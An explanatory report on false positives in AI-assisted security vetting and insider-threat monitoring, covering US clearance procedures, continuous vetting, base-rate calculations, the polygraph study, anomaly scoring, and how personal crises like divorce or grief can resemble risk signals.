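# False Positives in AI-Assisted Security Vetting and the Case for a Human Final Decision

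## How employees are vetted and monitored, and what counts as a false positive

Security vetting checks whether an employer can trust a person with sensitive information, places or systems. Governments vet civil servants, soldiers and contractors before giving them access to secrets, and many companies run lighter checks on staff who handle money, customer data or valuable designs. Checks continue after people are hired, with some software searching official records for signs of trouble in their lives and other software monitoring what they do on their employer's computers. Spies and saboteurs are rare among people in positions of trust, so most of the people the software flags are innocent. A false positive is an alert or recorded judgement that wrongly identifies someone as a risk. People disagree about how many false positives an employer should tolerate and whether a trained person must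 always make the final decision.

### The route to a clearance

The US government describes its vetting process publicly in some detail. A security clearance is a formal decision that a person may have access to classified information. Its three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak could do. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the steps. Applicants need a conditional job offer and sponsorship from an agency or a cleared contractor. They then fill in a long questionnaire and often give fingerprints. The agency quickly checks credit, identity, citizenship and police databases, and may let the applicant start work on an interim clearance. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects records and, for some positions, interviews the applicant and people who know them.

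The file goes to an adjudicator, the trained official who decides whether a person gets or keeps a clearance. Adjudicators across the government apply the same written guidelines, but these leave room for judgement. Walsh and colleagues point out that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses, because each weighs it against its own mission. This makes errors harder to count, since two agencies can reach different decisions about the same person from the same file.

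The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. Overbaugh (2026), then its acting director, told Congress in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* that the agency conducted 426,400 investigations at Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret in fiscal year 2025, and that its vetting services cover more than four million people.

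### From periodic reviews to continuous checks

For decades, the government did little to check on clearance holders between scheduled reviews, relying instead on people to report their own problems or their colleagues'. Investigators re-examined Secret clearance holders every ten years and Top Secret holders about every five, according to Federal News Network's *A long path ahead on security clearance reform* (2015).

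In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a valid clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Reviews afterwards found that since his last background investigation he had been in several firearms incidents and had been disciplined for misconduct. A few months before the shooting, Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, had leaked many classified documents. That October a Pentagon official, Stephen Lewis, told a Senate committee that the two cases had shown the need to change the clearance process (Roulo, 2013, *Navy Yard Shootings Prompt Security Clearance Process Review*).

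The idea predates the scandals, which mainly made it more urgent. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, trace it to a presidential order of 2008 and to a pilot system with roots well before that. The Alexis case supports the idea better than the Snowden case does. Firearms incidents tend to leave police records, and frequent searches of those records could plausibly have brought Alexis to someone's attention. It is much less clear what a search of arrests and credit files would have revealed about Snowden. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets the rules for national-security vetting, concedes in its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) that record checks are not guaranteed to prevent a malicious insider from disclosing secrets.

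The replacement, continuous vetting, automatically and repeatedly checks records on people already cleared. The government made it the core of a reform programme called Trusted Workforce 2.0, launched in 2018, and by 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared personnel. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an early success that officials liked to cite, an alert about a fugitive warrant for attempted murder. Under the old schedule, such a warrant could have gone unnoticed for years.

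DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 and 73 in the spring quarter of 2026. DCSA is still working through reinvestigations that agencies had already ordered, and agencies still use a small number to settle serious issues that continuous vetting has raised. Vetted staff also have to update their questionnaire every five years.

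Britain has moved more slowly. Its standard Security Clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, and its highest level of clearance can go seven years without one. *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes continuous evaluation as still largely an aspiration.

### Watching the employer's own networks

Continuous vetting draws on records from courts, police forces, banks and credit agencies. An insider-risk programme monitors activity inside an organisation to find and prevent harm by people with legitimate access. A large part of it is usually software that logs what staff do on the organisation's systems, including when they sign in, which files they open, and what they copy or send out. US federal agencies have had to meet common minimum standards for these programmes since 2012. Companies build their own, mostly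 to stop theft of designs and customer data.

Some monitoring enforces plain rules, such as a ban on copying restricted files to a private account. RUSI observes that software can be quite effective at this because the breach is unambiguous. Trouble is harder to notice when nobody has broken a rule. To find it, a program builds a baseline, the pattern of behaviour it treats as normal for a person or group, and flags any departure from it as an anomaly, whatever the cause. For example, it could flag an employee who starts working at three in the morning, whether that person is spying or is awake with a new baby.

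The evidence behind this harder task is weak. Luckey and colleagues found in 2019 that most behavioural approaches had little or no baseline data. In 2025 RUSI complained that some published lists of behavioural warning signs appeared to rest on little more than guesswork. Monitoring also misses what happens away from a keyboard, which only a colleague or manager may be in a position to see.

### Where AI is used now

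Most of the automation in continuous vetting is record matching, though press accounts tend to conflate the two systems and call both AI. ODNI describes a system that applies "business rules" to seven kinds of data: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. A business rule is an instruction that officials wrote in advance, for example to report any new arrest above a certain seriousness. The software compares incoming records with the rule and sends an alert when they match. It does not learn what is normal for the person. As of 2020, these checks did not include social media.

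Fixed rules also decide some cases, though only in the applicant's favour. In eAdjudication, software compares the questionnaire and the investigation results with a list of permissible values. It grants a favourable determination if every entry passes and otherwise sends the case to a human adjudicator. The software does not investigate or weigh mitigating circumstances, according to *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. This kind of automation is spreading. The Performance Accountability Council reports that by mid-2026, 39 of a target 68 agencies had adopted a service that automatically adjudicates less complex cases, and Overbaugh promised Congress automated business rules for some public-trust positions and for interim Secret clearances.

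DCSA is now adding AI in the current sense to this process, but officials have described it only loosely. Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at the agency, told a conference in June 2026 that it was trying to have AI make "these little tiny decisions" and then bring them up to a human with a package of evidence. He said this could cut parts of the process from months to hours but did not name the systems, according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. In the same month, DCSA (2026) published a plan to have at least ten AI pilots in full use by early 2027 and pledged in it that "people will own every trust decision". Software already grants the easy cases, so the pledge does not fit the process if read literally. It makes more sense as a promise about refusals and revocations, where a mistake harms the individual.

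DCSA's insider-threat centre uses AI separately. Its director, James Shappell, said in August 2025 that the centre was combining AI with structured checklists that trained assessors use to judge the risk of workplace violence and of terrorism. MeriTalk reported that the aim was to sort signals of risk and bring in a human analyst sooner. As of 2026, written rules seem to produce most continuous-vetting alerts and clear many simple cases, while AI has begun to prepare material for the people who judge the rest. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much an AI system's small decisions shape what those people see.

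### From anomaly to action

Several steps separate unusual data from a lost job, and much of the confusion about false positives comes from treating those steps as one. Suppose an engineer's account copies 3,000 files on a Sunday night. This is an anomaly because the engineer has never done it before. The monitoring software sends the security office an alert, which means somebody should investigate but is not itself a finding. If an analyst then establishes that the engineer copied the files, and rules out a scheduled backup or a colleague using the same machine, the copying is a verified fact.

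The fact still needs an assessment, a judgement about what it means. The engineer's manager may have asked for an archive before the project closed. If the assessor decides otherwise and records that the engineer is a security risk, that record is a label, and other people will act on it without repeating the assessment. The last step is action, which may be a conversation, closer supervision, suspended access or dismissal.

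Continuous vetting follows nearly the same path, but starts from a rule match rather than an anomaly. DCSA (2022) lists four stages: an alert arrives; staff assess whether it is valid and worth pursuing; investigators and adjudicators gather facts; and an adjudicator upholds, suspends or revokes the clearance, after which the person may have a right of appeal. The validity check is fairly mechanical. According to the trade guide *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an analyst confirms that the record concerns the right person, meets the threshold for an alert, and contains information that hasn't already been evaluated. By mid-2025, there were more than 100,000 alerts a quarter.

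Under the rules that ODNI quotes, agencies may use derogatory information from automated checks only as an investigative lead and may not act on it without follow-up and review. People outside the process do not always see alerts as only leads. Clearance holders, for instance, worry when their file shows an entry from Rap Back, the FBI service that notifies an agency of new criminal-history events. ClearanceJobs' *Rap Back Notification in DISS and Your Clearance* (2026) explains that an entry may record only a completed review, and that many alerts close without affecting anyone's eligibility.

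### What counts as a false positive

The basic terms come from sorting people by whether the system flagged them and whether they are really a risk. The example below uses invented numbers for an employer with 1,000 staff.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 4 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) |
| Not a risk | 50 (false positives) | 945 (true negatives) |

A false negative is a real risk that the system or the reviewer misses. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, here 50 out of 995, or about 5 per cent. This differs from the share of flagged people who are innocent, which here is 50 out of 54.

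Filling in the table requires knowing who the real risks are. In practice nobody does, so researchers have to use a substitute. Baweja and colleagues took the human adjudicator's decision as the right answer and counted a false alarm whenever the software held back a case that a human then approved. Humans approved all but one of the 6,331 Secret-level cases in their sample, so practically every case the software held back was a false alarm. Loosening the rules reduced false alarms by about 9 per cent with no increase in wrongly approved cases, but a sample with a single refusal could hardly have revealed an increase. Human approval is also only a prediction and can be wrong, as it was when Alexis was approved.

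False positives also differ in what went wrong, and the remedy depends on which error it was.

Sometimes the record is wrong or belongs to someone else. A court clerk mistypes a date of birth, or two people share a name, and an arrest ends up in the wrong person's file. These errors are the easiest to correct because the facts can be checked. The continuous-vetting rules require agencies to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that damaging information is about the person under review.

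In other cases the record is accurate but the event has no bearing on risk. Under the eAdjudication rules, an applicant who misremembers the month of their graduation fails the automated screen because the date does not match the school's, though the mismatch is no sign of disloyalty. Baweja and colleagues found that credit reports caused more false alarms than any other part of the file. More careful identity checks do not help in these cases. Someone has to know or find out what the event means in that person's life, or the people who write the rules have to stop counting it.

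The remaining type of error is a label that overstates a real concern. An employee who takes a restricted document home to finish a report has broken a rule, and a sensible employer will want to respond. But recording that employee as an insider threat puts them in the same category as a spy. The field's broad terminology encourages this. Luckey and colleagues define an insider threat to include people who might do harm unintentionally, and for that reason they recommend sorting cases by intent instead of simply dividing them into threats and non-threats. Such cases fit badly into a two-by-two table because the person is neither clearly a risk nor clearly innocent, and an evaluation that counts only yes-or-no outcomes will score the label as correct. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* page does describe milder outcomes, such as working with the cleared person to resolve a problem before it grows,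 with suspension or revocation only "in some cases". Choosing among these outcomes requires a judgement about severity, which a more accurate database would not provide.

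## Estimating how many innocent people a system will flag

An employer can estimate a system's false alarms before switching it on. The estimate needs three numbers: the base rate, which is the share of real risks among all the people checked; the detection rate, which is the share of real risks the system flags; and the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent people it flags. Together, they give the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are real risks. A system can do well in tests and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, so anyone who plans or judges a programme should calculate this value first.

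### A worked example

Suppose an employer has 100,000 staff, 10 of whom are insiders who mean harm. A system that detects 80 per cent of insiders and flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 8 of the 10 insiders and about 2,000 of the other 99,990 people. The security office would then have about 2,008 people to look into, of whom only 0.4 per cent are insiders, or one for every 250 innocent colleagues.

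The same steps work for an employer of any size. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Among N people, N × b are real risks, and the system flags N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) people are innocent, and it flags N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts removes N and leaves:

positive predictive value = (b × d) ÷ [(b × d) + (1 − b) × f]

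This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Before the alert, the chance that a given employee was an insider was 1 in 10,000. After it, the chance is 0.00008 ÷ (0.00008 + 0.019998), or about 1 in 250. The alert raises the chance about 40 times, but the chance is still small because it started so low. That factor of 40 is the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. A likelihood ratio also measures how much weight an event such as a divorce deserves.

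A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies 97,998 of the 100,000 people correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

### Which number to improve

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
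| Starting example | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Detection rate 100% | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Detection rate 40% | 4 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| False-positive rate 0.2% | 8 | 200 | 3.8% |
| False-positive rate 10% | 8 | 9,999 | 0.08% |
| 100 insiders instead of 10 | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| 1 insider instead of 10 | 0.8 | 2,000 | 0.04% |

Better detection barely changes the result, because a detection rate of 80 per cent can rise by only a quarter, to 100 per cent, while the false-positive rate can fall by a much larger factor. Having ten times as many insiders would improve the last column as much as a tenfold cut in false positives, but the system would still flag about 2,000 innocent people. The false-positive rate is therefore the most important number that a designer can change. For half the alerts to be real in the starting example, the system could flag only 8 of the 99,990 innocent staff, a rate of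 0.008 per cent.

Language models have fallen far short of that in published tests. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports false-alarm rates of about 10 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 45 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though both models found all four threats in the data. Newer models may do better, but results vary widely. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two models with identical scores for identifying threats had false-positive rates of 2.1 and 81.3 per cent. The 2 per cent in the worked example is therefore fairly optimistic.

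### The polygraph study

The classic calculation of this kind concerns the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy used it to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report by a committee of scientists, calculates what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. The committee deliberately assumed greater accuracy than it thought the polygraph could achieve.

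A polygraph examination produces a score, and the threshold is the score at which the agency counts the result as a failure. The committee calculated results for three thresholds.

| Threshold | People who fail | Spies caught | Innocent people who fail | Spies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,606 | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Middle | 345 | 5 | 340 | 5 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, yet 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee also applied the sensitive threshold to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 suspects who failed, 4,000 (83 per cent) were guilty. Among the laboratory staff who failed the same test at the same threshold, 0.5 per cent were spies. A tool's record in criminal investigations is therefore weak evidence of how well it would screen a workforce.

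The National Research Council called the base rate "by far the most important" influence on the number of innocent people flagged per spy. The committee was comparing workforces with groups of suspects, so its base rates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and no realistic improvement to the test could make as much difference. The advice to work on the false-positive rate still holds, because an employer cannot raise the base rate among its staff to that of a group of suspects. It can, however, reserve the test for people against whom it already has other evidence.

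Simply testing fewer people achieves less. The Webster Commission reviewed FBI security after the bureau discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy. It wanted polygraphs only for staff who could do the most damage, and argued that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The committee replied that this would reduce the total number of false positives, but that a truthful person who took the test would be just as likely to fail it.

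The committee concluded that polygraph screening was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped giving screening tests without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Other agencies continued testing. The Defense Department ran 43,434 examinations in one year around 2011, according to a figure the Federation of American Scientists published from an internal study. Defense One's *The Trump administration's lie-detector campaign is more likely to hurt than help* describes a new wave of tests in 2025 to find people who leak to the press.

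The calculation leaves out the 3,903 admissions of misconduct, some involving serious crimes, that the Defense Department's tests also produced. Supporters of the polygraph have a fair point when they cite these, but people confess when they believe the machine works, whether or not it does. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which researchers secretly gave students advance information about a test. When questioned later, 13 of the 20 students wired to a fake lie detector admitted this, compared with 1 of the 20 who were not. Admissions may be a reason to keep a screening programme, but they are poor evidence that a failed test identifies a spy.

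### Why nobody knows the base rate

The committee's figure of 1 spy in 1,000 and the worked example's 1 in 10,000 are both illustrative. A real figure is hard to get because an employer knows only about the insiders it has caught. According to the National Research Council, an analyst might estimate the rate for espionage by adding the number of publicly known spies, the number the government caught but kept secret, and a guess at the number it never caught, then dividing the total by the number of people who had access to secrets in the same period.

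Outsiders can count only publicly known spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses only open sources and counts 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. According to an earlier edition of the count, which the History News Network quoted in 2002, government records contain further cases that remain classified. For the number of people with access, POGO's *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain* gives slightly more than 4 million clearance holders in fiscal year 2016, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013.

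Dividing 67 by 4 million gives a rate of about 1 in 60,000, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The calculation counts offenders from a 26-year period as if they had all been active at once, and some of them never held a clearance. It also leaves out everyone who escaped notice, and spies can go undetected for a long time, as John Walker did while betraying the US Navy for 20 years. If a tenth of the 67 were active at any one time and there were no others, the rate would be 1 in 600,000. If there were ten spies for each of the 67, it would be 1 in 6,000. The FBI's rate falls within that range, since the committee knew of one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents.

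For the employer with 100,000 staff, one in every 15,000 people flagged would be a real spy at the bottom of the range, and one in every 150 at the top. Even at the committee's rate of 1 in 1,000, only one in every 26 people flagged would be a spy. The system flags about 2,000 innocent people in all three cases, so a planner can predict the number of false alarms quite well without knowing how many spies there are. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers fraud defences, recommends reporting the predictive value across a plausible range of base rates, and vetting programmes could easily do the same.

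The base rate also depends on what the employer is looking for, and an agency that changes its target after seeing the results can make nearly any tool look accurate. Far more people have told a spouse something classified than have spied for a foreign power. Of the first 2,000 people tested in the Energy Department's programme, 85 showed a "significant response", and examiners cleared them after they admitted minor security lapses. If the target was espionage, all 85 were false positives, unless some were hiding something worse. Examiners seemed to count such admissions as successes. But officials had told the committee that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor lapse, so if those lapses were the target, the test missed a great many people who passed.

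### False alarms per event and per person

Software that monitors computers usually judges events, such as logins or file transfers, and each employee generates a great many of them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that looks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it looks for is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. If the software caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on just 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

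Axelsson concluded that the main limit on such software is how well it avoids false alarms, more than how well it recognises attacks. He expected guards to learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong. Nobody had yet run experiments on this in computer security, so the evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills, where most operators seemed to have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

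Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. Analysts often respond to false alarms by writing an exception, so that the rule no longer fires in that situation. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that, over nine years, people added exceptions to a public collection of detection rules 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and that 87 per cent of exceptions were still in force three years later. Each exception may be sensible, but together they leave gaps that an attacker can use, so too many false positives can lead to false negatives.

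A very low false alarm rate per event can still mean a high rate per person. Suppose an employee generates 1,000 logged events on each of 250 working days. At Axelsson's demanding standard of 1 false alarm per 100,000 events, that employee would set off two or three false alarms a year. Similarly, a yearly check that wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent people would flag 18 per cent of them at least once in ten years, if each year's errors were unrelated. A buyer should therefore ask what a quoted rate measures and over what period.

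A system that flags only people who match many warning signs can still flag innocent people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that tracks 1,000 signs, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching. The chance of matching 15 particular signs is essentially zero, but the system flags anyone who matches *any* 15. Since an innocent person matches 5 on average, the system flags about 226 innocent people per million.

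That is a low rate, well under the 2 per cent of the worked example, but it can rise quickly. If the employer starts tracking 2,000 signs and leaves the threshold at 15, Pollanen's formula gives about 83,000 innocent people flagged per million. The employer could raise the threshold, but Pollanen's model covers only innocent people, so it cannot show how many real insiders the system would then miss. The simple version of the model also treats the signs as unrelated, whereas a divorce can change someone's address, credit file and working hours together.

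### Setting the threshold

When a test's accuracy is fixed, changing the threshold to miss fewer spies means flagging more innocent people, and vice versa. In the polygraph figures, going from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 3 more spies and flags 301 more innocent people, or about 100 for each extra spy. Going from the middle threshold to the sensitive one also catches 3 more spies but flags 1,258 more innocent people, or about 420 for each. The ratio rises because the strict threshold already catches the spies who are easiest to distinguish from innocent people.

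Decision theory has a rule for choosing. Let M be the cost of missing a real risk and F the cost of flagging an innocent person. The expected cost per person checked is:

b × (1 − d) × M + (1 − b) × f × F

The best threshold minimises this sum. Suppose that, given the evidence, the chance that someone is a real risk is p. The expected harm is p × M from leaving that person alone and (1 − p) × F from flagging them, so flagging is worthwhile when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false flag, the employer should flag anyone whose chance of being a risk is above 1 per cent.

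Under the rule, the most sensitive of the three polygraph thresholds is best if missing a spy does more than about 420 times the harm of a false flag. The middle threshold is best if the ratio is between about 100 and 420, and the strict one if it is between about 20 and 100. Below about 20, it would be better not to test anyone.

No dataset contains M or F. Records of whom a system flagged and what investigators found can't establish how many damaged careers are as bad as one undetected spy. Even the financial part of M is hard to estimate. The National Research Council notes that many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who naively tried to sell a few secrets, while a successful spy can do enormous damage. F also varies, since both the person flagged and the employer lose more when that person is a serving specialist with years of training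 than when they are a job applicant. The committee advised against putting these harms on a single numerical scale and wanted elected officials, or people they appoint, to make the choice.

Used in reverse, the rule still shows that an agency adopting the sensitive threshold is acting as if one missed spy were worse than 420 false flags, and someone should be willing to defend that ratio in public. The committee found little awareness among polygraph officials that setting a threshold was a policy choice. Individual examiners also make this choice, often without noticing. In a 1981 experiment cited by the committee, six interpreters read the same 30 polygraph charts and rated their confidence in each person's guilt. At the same point on the rating scale, the strictest interpreter would have wrongly failed 76 per cent of the innocent people and the most lenient 27 per cent.

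### When a flag only prompts a look

Defenders of sensitive systems reply that these calculations treat an alert as a verdict. If an alert only leads an analyst to spend a few minutes on a file, F is tiny and 250 false alarms per insider may be well worth accepting. The reply is right about alerts used this way. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes the same point about fraud: a bank can accept more false alarms from a system that triggers a call back to the customer before a large transfer than from one that blocks routine calls. Doctors also use cheap, imprecise tests to decide who needs a better one, as when a mammogram leads to a biopsy.

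The workload depends on how long each follow-up check takes. At two hours each, the 2,008 alerts in the worked example would occupy about two full-time analysts for a year. At 40 hours each, they would occupy about 45. The follow-up must also be accurate. Suppose it keeps 90 per cent of the real insiders on the list and clears 95 per cent of the innocent people. About 7 insiders and 100 innocent people would remain, so 93 per cent of those who had failed both the first screening and the follow-up would still be innocent. A further independent check of the same quality would leave about 6 insiders and 5 innocent people. Repeated checks can work, but only if each one brings in fresh evidence and does not repeat the mistakes of the last. The committee found that there was no more accurate test to follow the polygraph, and recommended using a failed result, if at all, only to start a detailed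 investigation.

A flag that only prompts an investigation can still harm an innocent person if the employer treats them differently while the case is open. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the Webster Commission found that the officers concerned were in practice suspended, sometimes for years, with "a devastating effect on morale". The Defense Department may place clearance holders with unexplained polygraph results on conditional access. In both agencies the flag was formally just a reason to investigate, but the investigation had no natural end, because an innocent person can rarely prove that they are not a spy. With an alert about an arrest, an analyst can get the court record and close the case. A flag is more likely to do little harm when it is based on a fact that someone can check than when it is based only on a person seeming suspicious.

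## How divorce, debt, illness and grief come to look like a threat

Monitoring software records data such as sign-in times, file transfers and court filings. Trouble at home, such as a divorce or the death of a parent, can change several of these in the same month, and the software usually cannot identify the cause. Some insider-risk programmes also count the trouble itself as a possible sign of risk, because a number of known spies were in a crisis when they began spying. An innocent employee can therefore attract attention both for the trouble and for its effects on their work.

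### How software scores an anomaly

Scoring starts with a baseline. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), guidance from a US membership body for the intelligence industry, describes AI that builds a baseline from login habits, file access and communications. A system may compare people with their own past, with colleagues in similar jobs, or with both. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) reduces an employer's logs to one record per person per day, covering after-hours activity, files opened and copied, email to outside addresses, and how much the person's activity differs from that of others in the same role.

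The simplest way to measure a departure is to compare behavior with a moving average, the average over a sliding window of recent days or weeks. Suppose an engineer has averaged two hours a week of work after 8 p.m., typically varying by one hour. In a week with eight late hours, the engineer is six hours above average, or six times the usual variation. The engineer's teammates average three late hours and typically vary by two and a half, so the same week is five hours above their average, or only twice their usual variation.

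A moving average handles one measure at a time. An isolation forest looks for unusual combinations. The program picks a measure at random, such as late hours, and splits the staff into two groups at a random value. It then picks another measure, splits the groups again, and continues until everyone is alone. A typical employee sits in a crowd and takes many splits to separate, while an unusual one ends up alone quickly. The program repeats the whole procedure many times and averages the number of splits, h, for each person. The score is:

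anomaly score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

Here c is the average number of splits for a sample of that size, about 10 for 256 people. An employee who is isolated after the average number of splits scores 0.5. If the engineer is isolated after four, the score is about 0.76. The method suits this field because it needs no examples of real insiders, which are scarce, but without them it can measure only how unusual someone is.

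The designer then puts the results on a common scale and adds them up. Suppose the engineer's week ranks above 99 per cent of the engineer's own past weeks, above 90 per cent of the team's weeks, and above 95 per cent of all staff on the isolation forest. If the designer gives the first figure half the weight and the others a quarter each, the combined score is about 96. With a threshold of 95, the system sends an alert. The score would be the same whether the engineer was copying designs at night or staying late to avoid an empty flat. The same late evenings raised all three figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

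### What each event changes

The table lists some common effects of four events. Few people will show all of them.

| Event | Records outside work | Behaviour at work | What it can resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | Court filing, new address, closed joint accounts, new loans | Leave for hearings, private calls, late evenings in the office | Money trouble, secretive contacts |
| Debt | Missed payments, court judgment, second job | Extra shifts, less holiday, curt messages | A motive to sell secrets |
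| Illness | Medical bills, travel for treatment | Irregular leave, night-time sign-ins, files sent home, lower output | Data theft, disengagement |
| Grief | Probate filing, inheritance, sudden travel, perhaps abroad | Unplanned leave, odd hours, fewer and flatter messages | Unexplained wealth, foreign contact, disengagement |

Continuous vetting can pick up much of the second column, but a single entry can mislead. Herbig counted 44 of 209 American offenders (21 per cent) who were described by acquaintances or in press reports as having unexplained wealth while they were spying. A bereaved employee who uses an inheritance to pay off a mortgage and buy a car looks much the same until someone asks where the money came from.

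INSA reports that companies also use sentiment analysis, software that estimates the emotional tone of messages, to find "emotional disengagement", which it calls a frequent precursor to resignation or sabotage. Early warning signs include changes of tone, shifts in what a person accesses, and dips in productivity. Grief and depression can easily cause all three. INSA warns that AI can misread behaviour and that employers should not treat every disengaged employee as a threat. But it still wants employers to evaluate every pattern of disengagement "through a risk lens", including those caused by grief.

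### Why programmes watch personal events

Vetting programmes have reason to look at divorce, debt, illness and grief, because some people have spied during or soon after them. Harold Nicholson, a CIA branch chief, went through a bitter divorce and custody fight that ended in 1994, leaving him paying a quarter of his salary to his former wife. Within months he offered to work for Russian intelligence, which paid him $300,000 over the next two years. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, lost his mother suddenly and then did most of his spying during the three years he nursed his wife through cancer before she died.

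Herbig (2008), in *Changes in Espionage by Americans*, looked for such events in the lives of 173 American spies and would-be spies. In 57 cases (33 per cent), she found at least one in the six to eight months before the first attempt at espionage. Her list covers deaths and terminal illness among family and friends, separation and divorce, marital discord, affairs, moving house, threatened suicide and sudden changes in behaviour, as well as happy events such as an engagement or a new relationship. She counted debt separately and found that it contributed to the decision to spy in 30 to 40 per cent of cases in each period she studied.

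In Herbig's later count of 209 offenders, 9 per cent had separated or divorced in the six months before they began, 3 per cent had lost a relative or close friend, and 2 per cent had faced a diagnosis of terminal illness. Debt trouble was far more common, at 33 per cent. Herbig distinguishes a crisis, which builds up over months, from a trigger, the last event before a person acts. For example, a divorce might be the crisis and another lawyer's bill the trigger. She identified separation or divorce as a trigger in only five of the 209 cases, and an immediate financial crisis in 16.

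The count is weaker support for using software that looks for sudden changes in behaviour. Observers reported radically different behaviour before the spying began in only 16 cases, about 8 per cent, and in nine of those it continued afterwards. Colleagues may have missed or kept quiet about some changes, and software might have caught what they missed, but the figure is still little evidence that future spies usually start acting strangely.

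The "critical path" model puts these events into a sequence. In Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), the path has four parts:

- **Predispositions** that people bring to the job, such as a psychiatric disorder, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary.
- **Stressors**, which may be personal, professional or financial, and may be welcome events as well as unwelcome ones.
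- **Concerning behaviours**, such as security violations, quarrels with colleagues or unreported travel.
- **A poor response by the employer**, which may ignore the problem or make it worse.

The model has been influential, and CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes two decades of development and review by researchers and practitioners. One of the model's strengths is that it treats stress, such as a divorce, as a concern mainly when it falls on someone with existing vulnerabilities. Shaw and Sellers emphasize that only a small minority of people with those vulnerabilities go on to do harm. The model also gives the employer some responsibility. Shaw and Sellers describe a dismissed executive who later hacked his former company and said his motive was the rude, humiliating way security staff had treated him. On this account,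 a clumsy investigation of a grieving employee could create the risk that the investigators were looking for.

Problems arise when an employer uses the path to predict who will do harm. Shaw and Sellers propose giving people points for each factor and comparing their totals with those of known cases, to help investigators decide where to look first. But they concede that the ability to predict who will commit a harmful act is "not well established".

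### How much a crisis proves

Studies of spies show what share of them had a crisis. To judge whether a crisis is evidence of spying, an employer also needs to know what share of other people had one. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second.

Herbig gives no matching figure for staff who did not spy, but 15 per cent is a reasonable assumption. In *Reciprocal relationships between stress and depressive symptoms*, which uses the British health database UK Biobank, about 40 per cent of participants had suffered a bereavement, serious illness, separation, financial difficulty or similar event in the previous two years. If such events are spread evenly over time, about 14 per cent of people would have one in any seven months. In a Hong Kong survey, *Effects of Depressive Symptoms and Family Satisfaction*, about 30 per cent of people had a stressful event in a year, or about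 19 per cent in seven months. Its list of events includes a heavier workload, so it is broader in some ways than Herbig's.

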